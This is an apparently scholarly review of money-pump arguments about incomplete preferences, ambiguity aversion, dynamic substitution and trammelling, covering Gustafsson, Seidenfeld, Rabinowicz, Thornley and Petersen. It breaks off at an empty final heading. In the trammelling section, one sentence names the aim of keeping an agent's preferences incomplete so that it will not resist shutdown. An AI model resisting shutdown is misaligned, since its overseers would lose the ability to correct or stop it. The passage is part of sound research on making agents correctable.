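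To have complete preferences, an agent with limited time and memory needs only a way of ranking whatever options it comes to compare. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the worry that completeness demands too much memory, but it doesn't help an agent that has compared its options and found that its models disagree.

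Gustafsson's argument for completeness matters to the rest of his case because his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. If an agent may have gaps in its preferences, these later arguments do not apply to it as they stand.

### When preferences are complete

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that an agent is exploitable too if it completes its preferences but still treats unknown probabilities differently from known ones, as maximin does. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and stay so as it learns, and they leave incomplete preferences to Gustafsson's book and a later paper of his.

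In one example, someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities prefers a $100 bet on heads to one on red, and a $100 bet on tails to one on black. Before the agent learns the results, someone will tell it whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads and red or tails and black.

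If the coin and the color match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on tails pays exactly when a bet on black does, so the agent should be indifferent between the two bets in each pair. If they don't match, the result is either heads and black or tails and red, so a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on black does, and a bet on tails pays exactly when a bet on red does.

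Now consider how the agent would rank the bets on tails and black after learning that there is no match. Since its preferences are complete, there are only two possibilities:

- It prefers tails to black. It must then also prefer red to heads, because those bets now pay in the same cases as tails and black. After a match, red is exactly as good as heads. So the agent prefers heads to red now, but will find red at least as good whatever it learns.
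- It finds black at least as good as tails. After a match, the two are equally good. So the agent prefers tails to black now, but will find black at least as good whatever it learns.

Either way, the agent can foresee losing one of the two preferences that made it averse to unknown probabilities. The proof works the same way for an agent that likes unknown probabilities.

The maximin agent shows how this costs money. In one of its models, 25% of the balls are red, and in the other, 75% are.

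| | Model 1: 25% red | Model 2: 75% red | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, before learning | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Red, before learning | $25 | $75 | $25 |
| Heads, after a match | $25 | $75 | $25 |
| Red, after a match | $25 | $75 | $25 |
| Heads, after no match | $75 | $25 | $25 |
| Red, after no match | $25 | $75 | $25 |

Suppose the agent holds a bet on heads that comes with a $1 charge, which it values at $49. It can pay another dollar to keep this bet and learn nothing. Otherwise, it will find out whether there is a match and can then swap its bet for a bet on red without the charge. After either answer, the bet on heads is worth $24 to it and the bet on red is worth $25, so it will swap. Declining to pay therefore means ending up with a bet on red, which it now values at only $25. So it pays the dollar, and would have paid almost $24, although it could have kept its original bet for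 free by listening to the answer and not swapping.

A naive agent also loses. If it holds a bet on red with a $1 bonus, it swaps that bet for the bet on heads with the $1 charge, planning to keep the new bet. When it learns whether there is a match, it swaps again for a plain bet on red, and so loses its bonus.

Elga and Gustafsson need fewer assumptions than Seidenfeld did. They don't use lotteries with given probabilities or assume dynamic substitution. Their main assumption about learning is that the agent's preferences depend only on outcomes compatible with what it knows at the time. This differs from the sure-thing principle, which restricts what the agent prefers before it learns anything. They also don't need to assume that the agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice, because the agent in their tree pays at its first move and has no further choices.

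The proof assumes that the agent is not resolute. A resolute agent could decline to pay, hear whether there is a match and keep its bet on heads. The proof also doesn't cover the Allais agent, whose probabilities are precise. If that agent prefers a bet on heads to an equal bet on red, it thinks heads is more likely than red, so it will also prefer the bet on black to the bet on tails.

### Where the proof needs completeness

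The proof assumes that the agent can rank tails against black after learning that there is no match. An agent with a unanimity preference cannot, because tails now has a 25% chance and black a 75% chance under model 1, and the reverse holds under model 2. Neither case in the proof applies to this agent, so the proof does not show a reversal. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent with unanimity preferences never has a foreseen reversal if it updates each of its models and keeps them all.

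A unanimity agent would not have the preferences the proof starts from either. If heads is a better bet than red under some model, heads is more likely than red under that model. Tails is then less likely than black, and so a worse bet. An agent that needs its models to agree therefore can't prefer both heads to red and tails to black, and with the two models above it has neither preference.

In the maximin agent's position, with the bet on heads and the $1 charge, this agent will swap to red after a match, which saves it the dollar. If there is no match, it has no preference between keeping heads and swapping to red, so it may do either. If it keeps heads, it will have held a bet on heads throughout and paid the charge only half the time, which is worth $49.50 under both models. If it swaps to red, it will have a bet worth $25 under one model and $75 under the other, which is incomparable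 with the bet it started with. Paying a second dollar would get it $48 for certain under both models. That is worse than one of the two bets it might get by waiting and not better than the other, so it should not pay, even by Gustafsson's precaution.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument therefore does not apply to unanimity preferences, so the case against them must rely on the money pumps that exploit preferential gaps. All of these pumps require separability, and the one that forces the agent to pay also requires the precaution. The case against maximin is harder to resist because it requires separability but not the precaution.

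The exemption is easy to lose, however. Suppose the agent uses Levi's rule and breaks ties by maximin. If there is no match, both bets are admissible, and the agent chooses red because maximin ranks it higher, at $25 against $24. If there is a match, the agent swaps to red anyway. At the start, it is therefore choosing between $48 and a bet on red. Both are admissible, so it applies maximin and takes the $48. It pays the same dollar as the maximin agent, even though its preferences are incomplete.

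## Must equally good options be interchangeable at later choices?

McClennen objects, as Rabinowicz explains, that dynamic substitution closely resembles an older principle that the Allais agent already rejects. Under that principle, replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery as good as before. The Allais agent finds Y as good as a sure $650,000, but prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of the money. If equally good prizes aren't interchangeable when chance alone determines the prize, it is hard to see why they should be interchangeable when chance leads to a choice and the agent picks the prize.

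Because his opponents don't find dynamic substitution obvious, Seidenfeld (1988), in *Rejoinder*, tried to derive it from assumptions that a sophisticated agent already makes, all stated without reference to independence.

### Seidenfeld's proof

The proof has three assumptions:

- Ordering: whatever set of plans the agent faces, it chooses according to the same complete and transitive ranking of plans.
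- Stability: the agent's preferences among options don't change as it moves through the tree.
- Dynamic feasibility: the agent can count on a plan only if backward reasoning supports each later move in it.

Suppose the agent finds two options, o and o′, equally good, and two plans differ only in whether the agent takes o or o′ at some later choice.

1. Put both plans in a decision tree whose only other plan is worse than either. By stability, o and o′ are still equally good when the agent reaches the later choice, so it may take either. By dynamic feasibility, both plans are therefore acceptable at the start, and the worse plan isn't. By ordering, two plans that are both acceptable in the same decision are equally good.
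2. Being equally good is transitive, so we can make further swaps at other choices, and all the resulting plans will be equally good.
3. In an ordering, if one of two equally good plans is acceptable, so is the other. A swap therefore never affects whether a plan is acceptable.

If the proof works, McClennen's objection fails, because reasoning backwards would commit an Allais agent to dynamic substitution, whatever it thinks about lotteries.

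### What to expect of oneself in a tie

Rabinowicz finds a gap in step 1. In his counterexample, the agent first chooses between waiting and settling for nothing. If it waits, there is an 11% chance that E happens and it can choose between Y and $650,000. If E doesn't happen, it gets nothing. Both plans that involve waiting are clearly better than settling for nothing, so step 1 implies that both are acceptable. But their acceptability depends on what the agent expects to do when it reaches the tie, which the proof leaves unspecified.

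If the agent expects to follow its plan unless it has a positive reason not to, it can count on carrying out either plan, since after E it will have no reason to switch. The plan to take Y gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, and the plan to take the money an 11% chance of $650,000. It prefers the first, so only that plan is acceptable, and step 1 is false. The economist Geir Asheim had developed a similar treatment of ties, but Rabinowicz suspects that Seidenfeld would not accept it.

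The agent might instead expect to pick at random, with an equal chance of taking Y or the money. Then it can't count on carrying out either plan. At the start, it can only decide to wait and then take one or the other. Since neither complete plan is feasible, neither is acceptable, and step 1 fails again.

Rabinowicz then tries to rescue the proof by relaxing the definition of a feasible plan to include any plan the agent might carry out. Both plans now qualify. But an agent that may not finish a plan shouldn't value it as if it certainly will. It should value the plan by what will happen if it starts on it. Starting on either plan gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 5.5% chance of $650,000, and otherwise nothing. The two plans are therefore equally good and both are acceptable, so step 1 holds.

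Ordering is now the problem, because a plan's value depends on which other plans are available. Rabinowicz shows this by improving the alternative to waiting so that it gives a small certain sum, say $10, plus an 11% chance of $650,000.

| Options if the agent waits and E happens | What waiting gives it | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Y or $650,000, picked at random | 5% chance of $5 million and 5.5% chance of $650,000 | Yes |
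| Y only | 10% chance of $5 million | Yes |
| $650,000 only | 11% chance of $650,000 | No |

When both options are available, waiting and taking the money is an acceptable plan. If we remove Y, the same plan becomes unacceptable, because the agent can no longer get Y by waiting. A fixed ranking of plans can't produce this result, since removing one plan would leave the others in the same order. The agent therefore has no reason to accept ordering in the form the proof needs. The last two rows also show that dynamic substitution fails, since the agent waits when only Y is on offer but not when only the equally good $650,000 is.

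Unlike the Allais agent, an expected utility maximiser doesn't need to settle how it will choose between equally good options. If Y and $650,000 have the same expected utility, an 11% chance of reaching the choice between them is worth the same to the maximiser whether it follows a plan, picks at random or always takes the money.

### The exchange of 2000

Rabinowicz made this criticism in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* and again in a 1997 article. Seidenfeld answered that the proof applies only to agents whose preferences are stable throughout, and that Rabinowicz had not taken this condition seriously enough.

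He starts from the point that we need tiebreak rules to reveal indifference. An agent that takes one of two options may prefer it, or may just have had to take something. An indifferent agent should be equally content to follow a rule that favours the first option or one that favours the second.

The maximin agent with the Ellsberg urn shows why ties are awkward for anyone who violates independence. Suppose a coin toss gives it a bet on black after heads and a choice between black and yellow after tails. After tails it doesn't care which tiebreak rule it follows, but before the toss it cares a good deal, because the arrangement is worth $33 to it if ties go to yellow and only $17 if they go to black. Seidenfeld denies that indifference can be stable in cases like this. If he is right, the Allais agent in Rabinowicz's tree doesn't meet the proof's conditions and so can't be a counterexample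 to it.

In his rejoinder, Rabinowicz tries to meet this objection by clarifying what stable preferences are. Stability could mean that after E the agent ranks Y against $650,000 as it did at the start, when it considered them by themselves. The Allais agent can satisfy this condition, since it finds the two equally good at both times. Stability could also mean that after E the agent ranks them as it earlier ranked the plans that lead to them. The Allais agent can't satisfy both conditions, because it prefers the plan that leads to Y. An agent that satisfies both must rank the plans as it ranks the prizes, which is what independence requires. So McClennen's complaint applies again if the proof needs both conditions, and Rabinowicz's counterexample stands if it needs only the first.

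Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, replied once more by separating these comparisons. A called-off act is one that takes effect only if some event happens, such as "Y if E happens, otherwise nothing". With the Allais options, the comparisons are as follows:

| When | What the agent compares | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Y if E happens, against $650,000 if E happens, with nothing otherwise | Prefers Y |
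| At the start | Y against $650,000, by themselves | Equally good |
| At the start | Y against $650,000, supposing that E happens | Equally good |
| After E | Y against $650,000 | Equally good |

Independence connects the first row to the second, the assumption that E has no value of its own connects the second to the third, and stability over time connects the third to the fourth. Stability here concerns only the change from supposing E to learning it, so Seidenfeld can no longer be accused of putting independence into the definition. Of these three conditions, the Allais agent violates only independence.

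Seidenfeld argues that an agent that breaks this connection will be inconsistent in some sequential decision. He constructs two called-off acts that are both admissible in the same decision, although the agent strictly prefers one of them. Rabinowicz's tree contains such a pair if we count a plan as admissible whenever each move in it is permitted at the time. The agent may wait, and after E it may take either Y or the money, so both plans are admissible. But it prefers the plan of taking Y, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, to the plan of taking the money, which gives an 11% chance of $650,000.

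In a single choice, an agent with an ordering would contradict itself by doing this, since it would be willing to take an option it ranks below another available one. In a tree, whether it contradicts itself depends on how we treat the tie. If the agent follows its plan, it will not adopt the plan to take the money, so only one of the pair is admissible. If it picks at random, both plans amount to waiting to see what it does, and it ranks neither above the other. Seidenfeld's pair is troubling for an agent that judges plans as if it were sure to finish them but accepts them because it might finish them. Rabinowicz had already argued against combining these two ways of assessing plans.

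### Where Steele finds the crux

Steele thinks Seidenfeld's argument is better than his critics have allowed. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, she reviews the criticisms and concludes that the argument depends on how an agent should model its own future choices between branches it finds equally good. On this reading, Seidenfeld doesn't need to claim that dynamic substitution is self-evident, and the failure of his 1988 proof is less damaging.

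We can quantify the Allais agent's difficulty with the risk weights used earlier, which halve small chances and give $5 million a utility of 1.5 and Y a value of 0.9. The $650,000 must then also have a utility of 0.9.

| What the agent expects to do in the tie | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Take Y | 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 |
| Pick at random | 0.0525 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.062 |
| Take $650,000 | 0.055 × 0.9 = 0.050 |

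If the alternative to waiting is worth 0.07, the agent's first move depends on what it expects to do at a later choice between options it considers equally good. It can't predict that choice from its preferences at that point, so it needs a further assumption about itself and has to justify relying on it.

Agents that violate independence can also care how they settle a tie. Bradley and Stefánsson note that people who value fairness or dislike unknown probabilities may strictly prefer to randomise between two options they find equally good. The maximin agent does this when it values a coin toss between black and yellow above either bet. By contrast, *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* points out that an agent following Buchak's theory sometimes values deciding by coin flip below choosing one of the options outright. Suppose the agent above weights a 21/22 chance at 0.75 and a 5/11 chance at 0.25.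 After E, tossing a coin between Y and $650,000 is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825 to it, while either option by itself is worth 0.9. This agent shouldn't literally toss a coin, although it might still be unable to predict which option it will take.

Steele accepts that one might still resist Seidenfeld's conclusion. Perhaps the simplest way is for the agent to let its original plan break ties. In Rabinowicz's tree, it plans to take Y and does so after E, when Y is no worse than its other options by its standards at that point. This agent needs much less self-control than McClennen's resolute agent, which has to pass up a sure million.

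But this defence works only for exact ties. Suppose the sure sum is $650,001. After E the agent slightly prefers the money, so a sophisticated agent expects to take it and values waiting at 0.050. If the sum is $649,999, the agent expects to take Y and values waiting at 0.075. Raising the sum by two dollars therefore lowers the value of waiting by a third, even though the agent has only an 11% chance of being offered it. A rule for ties does not remove this jump, because it applies only at exactly $650,000. An expected utility maximiser has no such jump, because near the tie its two options contribute almost the same amount to the value of waiting.

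The jump suggests that exact ties matter less than the exchange between Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz makes them seem. Ties reveal a disagreement between what the agent wants at the start and what it will want after E, but the settling and lock-in trees showed the same disagreement without ties. In those trees, the sophisticated agent's excuse was that a better plan is no use if one won't carry it out. Anyone who accepted that excuse can use it for the jump too, but the jump gives readers who found it weak another reason to doubt it.

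### Why Levi's agents pass

Levi's agent counts two options as equally good only when they tie under every model, so it makes no difference whether the agent follows its plan, picks at random or always takes the same option. For the Allais and maximin agents, the choice between equally good options can do harm.

But the maximin agent would also satisfy dynamic substitution if we allowed swaps only between options with equal expected utility under every model, since such a swap can't change a plan's lowest expected utility. It violates the principle because it also counts options as equally good when only their lowest expected utilities match, as with the bets on black and yellow. Levi's agent considers those bets incomparable, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

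We can see how much this exemption matters by extending the principle to any two options the agent would be equally free to choose. Suppose Levi's agent has the two models of the urn, and we offer it a choice between a bet on black with a $1 bonus and the toss of a fair coin, after which it can bet on black if the coin lands heads or on yellow if it lands tails.

| First move | Few black balls | Many black balls |
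|---|---|---|
| Bet on black with a $1 bonus | $18 | $51 |
| Coin toss, with yellow after tails | $33 | $33 |
| Coin toss, with black after tails | $17 | $50 |

If the agent chooses yellow after tails, Levi's rule allows either first move, since each is best under one model. If the agent chooses black there instead, the coin toss becomes a plain bet on black, which is a dollar worse than the alternative under both models, so the rule forbids it. Replacing one option with another that the agent was equally free to choose has made an acceptable plan unacceptable. Levi's agent fails the extended principle much as the Allais agent fails the original one.

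The exemption reflects a difference in how the two agents choose. If we add a cent to the bet on black, the maximin agent takes it over the bet on yellow, so it treats the original bets as equal. Levi's agent may still choose either bet after we add a dollar, so it doesn't treat them as equal. It therefore avoids the maximin agent's mistake of treating two options as equal at one point and relying on the difference between them at another. Seidenfeld has found a real advantage, but Levi's agent gets it by not ranking the pairs that cause the trouble.

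The agent could easily lose the advantage. Suppose it settles gaps by maximin, as Levi allows, and chooses between $25 and the coin toss. If it would choose yellow after tails, the toss is worth $33 under both models, so it takes the toss. If it would choose black after tails, the toss and the $25 are each best under one model, so by maximin it takes the $25. Yet every step of its procedure ranks black and yellow equally, and an extra cent on either would decide between them. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, finds rules of this kind very plausible, but argues that they depart further from expected utility theory than simply giving up ordering does.

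### Predicting a choice that preferences leave open

Even without a secondary rule, Levi's agent has to form some view about what it will do when it reaches a gap. In the earlier coin example, D is a bet on an event E if the coin lands heads and against E if it lands tails. The agent can buy D before the toss, or see the result first and then either buy D for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05. Suppose the price before the toss is 0.39 this time, so buying then is worth 0.11.

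If the agent expects to follow a plan to look and then buy, looking is worth 0.15 under every model, so it looks. If it expects to pick at random after either result, it has an even chance of buying, and looking is worth 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10 under every model, so it buys at once. Like the maximin agent, it then refuses free information and passes up a plan that is better under all its models.

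The question of what to expect in a tie arises for the Allais agent only at exactly $650,000, but a similar question arises for Levi's agent over a wide range of sums. After heads, buying D is worth anything from −0.10 to 0.40, so the agent can't rank it against a sure sum between those figures.

Levi has a reason to reject the prediction that the agent will pick at random. He argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own options in a decision problem, and he credits Seidenfeld with helping to persuade him. The argument clearly covers the options an agent is deciding between now, but less clearly covers its later choices, because a sophisticated agent treats those as facts to predict. If the argument does cover later choices, the Allais agent can appeal to it too.

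The favourable result for Levi's agent came from assuming, for each model, that the agent would later make the best choices under that model. This is a strange prediction, because the models disagree about E, and nothing about E determines what the agent will do after seeing a coin. The assumption makes more sense as a way of choosing a plan, in which the agent finds the best plan under each model, adopts one and carries it out. But then Levi's agent relies on its plan to settle a gap, just as the Allais agent may rely on its plan to settle a tie.

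Levi's rule also has a limited mathematical advantage in decision trees. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) shows that backward induction works for Levi's rule and for maximality, but not for maximin. If an agent discards the later options that Levi's rule forbids, then works back to the start and applies the rule to the remaining plans, it ends up with the same plans as if it had compared all of them. With maximin, the agent may discard a later move that belongs to its best plan, such as buying D after heads.

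A more demanding condition requires the agent's solution to a whole tree to agree with its solution to each later part considered alone. In *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, Huntley and Troffaes (2009) proved that this requires a complete and transitive ranking, which Levi's rule doesn't provide. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) finds that almost no rule except maximising expected utility meets the condition in general, though others can if one restricts the trees or the rule. Levi's rule fails the condition in the earlier money pump, where it allows A-minus at the later choice but not when applied to the whole tree.

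### What would settle the dispute

Seidenfeld has a harder task than Rabinowicz. Dynamic substitution is meant to bind every sophisticated agent, so Rabinowicz needs only one reasonable way of handling ties that allows an agent to violate it. Letting the agent's plan break the tie looks reasonable, and Seidenfeld would have to show that doing so is irrational.

Seidenfeld could appeal to separability, since the Allais agent takes Y after E because of a plan it made when E might not have happened. But Hammond's version of separability limits only which moves are permissible at a choice, and both moves are still permissible after E. A stricter version that also barred plans from influencing the pick among permissible moves would rule this out. It would also stop Levi's agent from using a plan to settle its gaps, and that agent might then refuse free information. To preserve the contrast between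 the two agents, Seidenfeld would need a reason why plans may settle gaps but not ties. It seems easier to defend letting plans settle ties but not gaps, because following a plan in a tie gives up nothing under any of the agent's models, while following one across a gap may give up a lot under some of them.

Another way to settle the matter would be to find a decision tree in which a failure of dynamic substitution harms the agent by its own standards, even though the tree involves no fee, dominated plan or abandoned plan. Seidenfeld's coin example is not such a tree, because the maximin agent chooses correctly by its own valuation both before and after the swap.

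## Do incomplete preferences need the same loyalty to the past?

The money pumps against incomplete preferences work only if the agent's past has no effect on its choices. Defenders of incompleteness can block them by letting the past affect the agent's choices, but McClennen protects agents that give up independence in the same way. If both defences require the same thing of an agent, giving up completeness has no advantage here.

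In the earlier money pumps, A is worth (10, 4) under the agent's two models, A-plus (11, 5), A-minus (9, 3) and B (4, 10). An agent whose past has no effect on its choices may swap A for B and then B for A-minus, unless it acts as if its preferences were complete or refuses swaps that could lead it to A-plus. So an agent that wants to keep its preferences incomplete and avoid both kinds of loss has to be resolute to some degree.

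### Options the agent has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that agents with incomplete preferences never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. If someone then offers it A-minus, it refuses, because it prefers A to A-minus. An agent that held B from the start has not turned down A, so it may accept the same offer.

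If the agent's preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it pick the worse of two options. Suppose the policy rules out an option F because F is worse than X, which the agent turned down. Anything worse than F is also worse than X, so the policy rules that out too, and no option it still allows is worse than F.

However, the policy might forbid every available option. Suppose the agent gives up A for B, B unexpectedly spoils, and the agent must choose between A-minus and a spoiled B worth (3, 3). Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A only if it can end up with something that isn't worse than A, and the policy will allow it to choose that option later.

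This protects the agent from losses but not from missed gains. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent must not follow a sequence if another available one would leave it at least as well off under every model and better off under at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. If it holds A and can reach A-plus by first trading for B, the rule forbids keeping A. The agent trades A for B, and may then keep B or trade it for A-plus.

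The Caprice Rule also keeps the agent from paying in Gustafsson's longer money pump, which has four choices. The possible results are A, B and slightly worse versions of each, and only A and B aren't worse than another possible result. The agent refuses the first two offers, which are worse versions of A. It then either accepts B or goes on to the last choice and takes A. By then it has turned down B, so the rule doesn't let it take B-minus, the worse version of B.

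An agent can use foresight even when it is uncertain about future offers. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will offer it A-plus after it takes B, and it would accept. Taking B then has an expected value of 0.5 × (11, 5) + 0.5 × (4, 10) = (7.5, 7.5). The agent can't rank this against A, so it may keep A.

If the agent leaves A, it will get either A-plus, which is better than A, or B, which is no worse, but this does not show that leaving A can only help. By the same reasoning, B is better than an even chance of A-plus or B-minus, and that gamble is better than A. But A is also better than an even chance of A-minus or B-plus, and that gamble is better than B, so the rankings form a circle. The agent's models do not support these rankings. Under model 1, for instance, B is worth 4, the gamble on A-plus or B-minus is worth 7, and A is worth 10.

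### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At any choice, the agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is acceptable now, which roughly means that the agent prefers no other available plan to it.
2. No other plan that is acceptable now was more choiceworthy earlier.

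The word "roughly" is needed because the rule also excludes any plan exactly as good as an excluded one. This makes no difference to an agent with unanimity preferences, because it is indifferent between two plans only if they tie under every model, so anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other.

After the agent has swapped A for B, keeping B and taking A-minus both meet condition 1. But at the start, B was an acceptable outcome and A-minus was not, because A was available and better. Condition 2 therefore excludes A-minus.

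Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable in finite decision trees whose structure they know, as long as their preferences stay the same. This holds both for agents that plan afresh at each choice and for agents that reason backwards from the end. If there are chance events, the proof for agents that plan afresh also requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for agents that reason backwards requires Condition 2, because without it they may accept a loss even if they consider every way they might settle a gap.

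For trees with chance events, Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and that its models differ only in their utilities, so the result does not cover the agent facing Ellsberg's urn. But part of it still holds for that agent, provided that every model gives each event a positive probability and the agent updates every model and discards none. As shown earlier, such an agent prefers another course after some event only if it already preferred a plan that included that course, in which case its original plan was never acceptable. So an agent that starts on an acceptable plan will never have to act against its preferences to finish that plan.

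Chance events do make the rule more demanding in another way. In the earlier coin example, the agent looks at the coin and then either buys the bet D for 0.35 or takes a sure 0.05. Taking 0.05 after heads belongs to one acceptable plan, and taking it after tails belongs to another. An agent that checks only whether its next move belongs to some acceptable plan could therefore take 0.05 whichever way the coin lands, even though buying D in both cases is worth 0.15 under every model. To rule this out, the agent has to stay loyal to one complete plan, including what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way, as a resolute agent does.

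### Acting against a present preference

Petersen's rule never requires the agent to choose something it now disprefers, because Condition 1 first removes every plan that is worse than another available plan. The past matters only in choosing among the remaining plans.

For the same reason, the rule can't help the Allais agent. In the settling tree, this agent prefers X once E has happened, so condition 1 excludes Y regardless of the agent's past. The agent is protected only if its plan overrides or replaces its preference for X.

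The coin example allows a closer comparison, because a maximin agent and a unanimity agent can both plan to look at the coin and then buy D whatever it shows.

| Comparison | Maximin agent | Unanimity agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: this plan or buying at once | Prefers this plan | Prefers this plan |
| After heads: buying or 0.05 | Prefers 0.05 | No preference |
| After tails: buying or 0.05 | Prefers 0.05 | No preference |

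After either result, the lowest value of buying is −0.10. When the maximin agent keeps to the plan, it therefore gives up 0.15 by its own valuation at the time. It would face a similar conflict with any sure sum between −0.10 and 0.15, because it would want to buy before the toss and want the sum afterwards. The unanimity agent would not face this conflict with any sum.

Loyalty to its past choices can still leave an agent with incomplete preferences much worse off. After swapping A for B, it refuses A-minus, which leaves it worse off by 5 if model 1 is right and better off by 7 if model 2 is. But it can't count the 5 as a loss without favouring model 1, whereas the maximin agent loses 0.15 by the only ranking it has.

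### Why should the past matter?

In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that Thornley's policy gives up separability and amounts to resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this version of resolute choice "the Conservative Approach", on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that such an agent never chooses against its preferences, so his objection to agents that do does not apply to it.

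He objects instead that the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. When it holds B and someone offers it A-minus, A is no longer available. A-minus isn't worse than anything the agent can still have, and having lost the chance of A gives it no reason to refuse. The same goes for the final choice between A and B-minus in the longer money pump. The agent originally rejected B-minus because it could have had B, but B is no longer available.

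Gustafsson is right that the agent has no reason at this point to think A-minus worse than B, but it has no reason to think A-minus better either. It has to choose somehow, and choosing on the basis of its past conflicts with its present reasons no more than tossing a coin would.

The Conservative Approach violates separability only if rationality requires agents to follow it, as Gustafsson accepts. His principle concerns which options are rational. An agent that follows the approach out of habit never takes A-minus after turning down A, but taking it would still be rational. If rationality requires the approach, A-minus is irrational for an agent that has turned down A but rational for one that hasn't, so separability fails.

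Each version has a drawback for defenders of incompleteness. An agent with the habit avoids the losses in practice, but the habit doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument that leaving A was irrational. That argument applies even to an agent that would have kept B. Making the policy a requirement answers him but requires giving up separability.

The Allais agent can't keep separability even if it treats resoluteness as a habit. If someone offered it X and Y by themselves, X would be its only rational choice. Separability then makes Y irrational after E as well, so a habit of taking Y would be a habit of choosing irrationally.

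Gustafsson also points out that avoiding money pumps can't fully justify the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. But defenders of incompleteness have other reasons for keeping preferences incomplete, such as evidence too weak to support a single probability. They need the policy only to show that an agent can act on these reasons without losing.

### Agents that forget

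*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why Gustafsson treats agents as if they had no memory. Gustafsson told Thornley that his objection doesn't depend on bad memory. He thinks an agent that remembers turning down A still has no reason to care that it did.

In practice, though, an agent that forgets it turned down A sees only a choice between B and A-minus, and it may take A-minus. It only needs to remember the best options it has turned down, because these rule out everything that the others would. If there are chance events, it also has to remember its complete plan.

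The resolute Allais agent also depends on memory, so the risk of forgetting is no reason to prefer it to an agent with incomplete preferences. An expected utility maximiser can choose well by considering only the options it still has.

### Trammelling

Even an agent with a perfect memory may come to act as if its preferences were complete. Each option it turns down rules out others, and over time these exclusions might add up to a full ranking. This is known as trammelling. It matters most to people who want an agent to keep its preferences incomplete, for example so that it won't resist being shut down.

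Petersen argues that trammelling can't happen if the agent knows its decision tree. He imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will choose, but it could just as well have set off for the water. Similarly, an agent that has swapped A for B will reliably refuse A-minus, but A-minus was never an acceptable result. The rule still left the agent free to end up with either A or B.

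The case is different when an option arrives unexpectedly. Suppose the agent thinks it can have only A or B. It takes B, and then someone offers it A-minus. The agent doesn't rank B against A-minus, yet it will reliably keep B to avoid ending up with something worse than A. Petersen accepts that one could call this trammelling. He proves that trammelling doesn't happen if the decision tree grows without adding new results. If new results appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far trammelling can go.

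To see how the limit works, suppose options fall into separate classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent may then always choose the best option in any class, because it can never have turned down a better one.

Unanimity preferences don't divide options into such classes. The agent can't rank A against B, but it ranks both above an option worth (3, 3), so that option would have to be in the same class as each of them. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't cover these agents. They keep some freedom. After giving up A for B, the agent will refuse anything worse than (10, 4), but it may still swap B for something worth (9, 5) or (12, 1).

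John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow dominated plans, replies that Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks one of its acceptable plans. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Wentworth thinks that if we care about how an agent behaves, it doesn't help that it could have picked a different plan.

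We can test this with an agent that makes two choices, keeps what it picks each time and adds up the values. It first chooses between A and B-plus, which is worth (5, 11), and then between A-plus and B.

| Picks | Total under the two models | Acceptable? | Expected utility maximiser that would do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A-plus | (21, 9) | Yes | One that follows model 1 |
| B-plus, then A-plus | (16, 16) | Yes | One that gives the models equal weight |
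| B-plus, then B | (9, 21) | Yes | One that follows model 2 |
| A, then B | (14, 14) | No | None |

Wentworth is right that each acceptable pair of picks looks like one an expected utility maximiser would make. Petersen answers that we can't tell from what an agent does what else it was free to do. Suppose we see the agent sometimes pick A and sometimes B-plus, and conclude that it is indifferent between them. We would then expect it always to pick A-plus over B, since A-plus is better than A and B is worse than B-plus, but it may well pick B.

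Petersen's answer shows that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the gaps in those preferences to affect the agent's behaviour throughout a plan. An agent might have no preference between A and B, but be able to get from A to A-plus by way of B. The rule lets it end up with either B or A-plus, but it has to leave A. An agent that stayed put whenever it lacked a preference would miss A-plus, so no rule can guarantee both that the agent stays put in such cases and that it never passes up a sure gain.

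Reliably refusing an option also differs slightly from having a preference against it. If the agent preferred B to A-minus, independence would require it to prefer B to an even chance of B or A-minus. Thornley's policy allows an agent that has given up A for B to accept this gamble, which is worth (6.5, 6.5) and so isn't worse than A. But half the time, the agent will end up with A-minus. If a coin toss between A and B, worth (7, 7), had been available at the start, the Caprice Rule would have forbidden the later gamble.

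### The difference that remains

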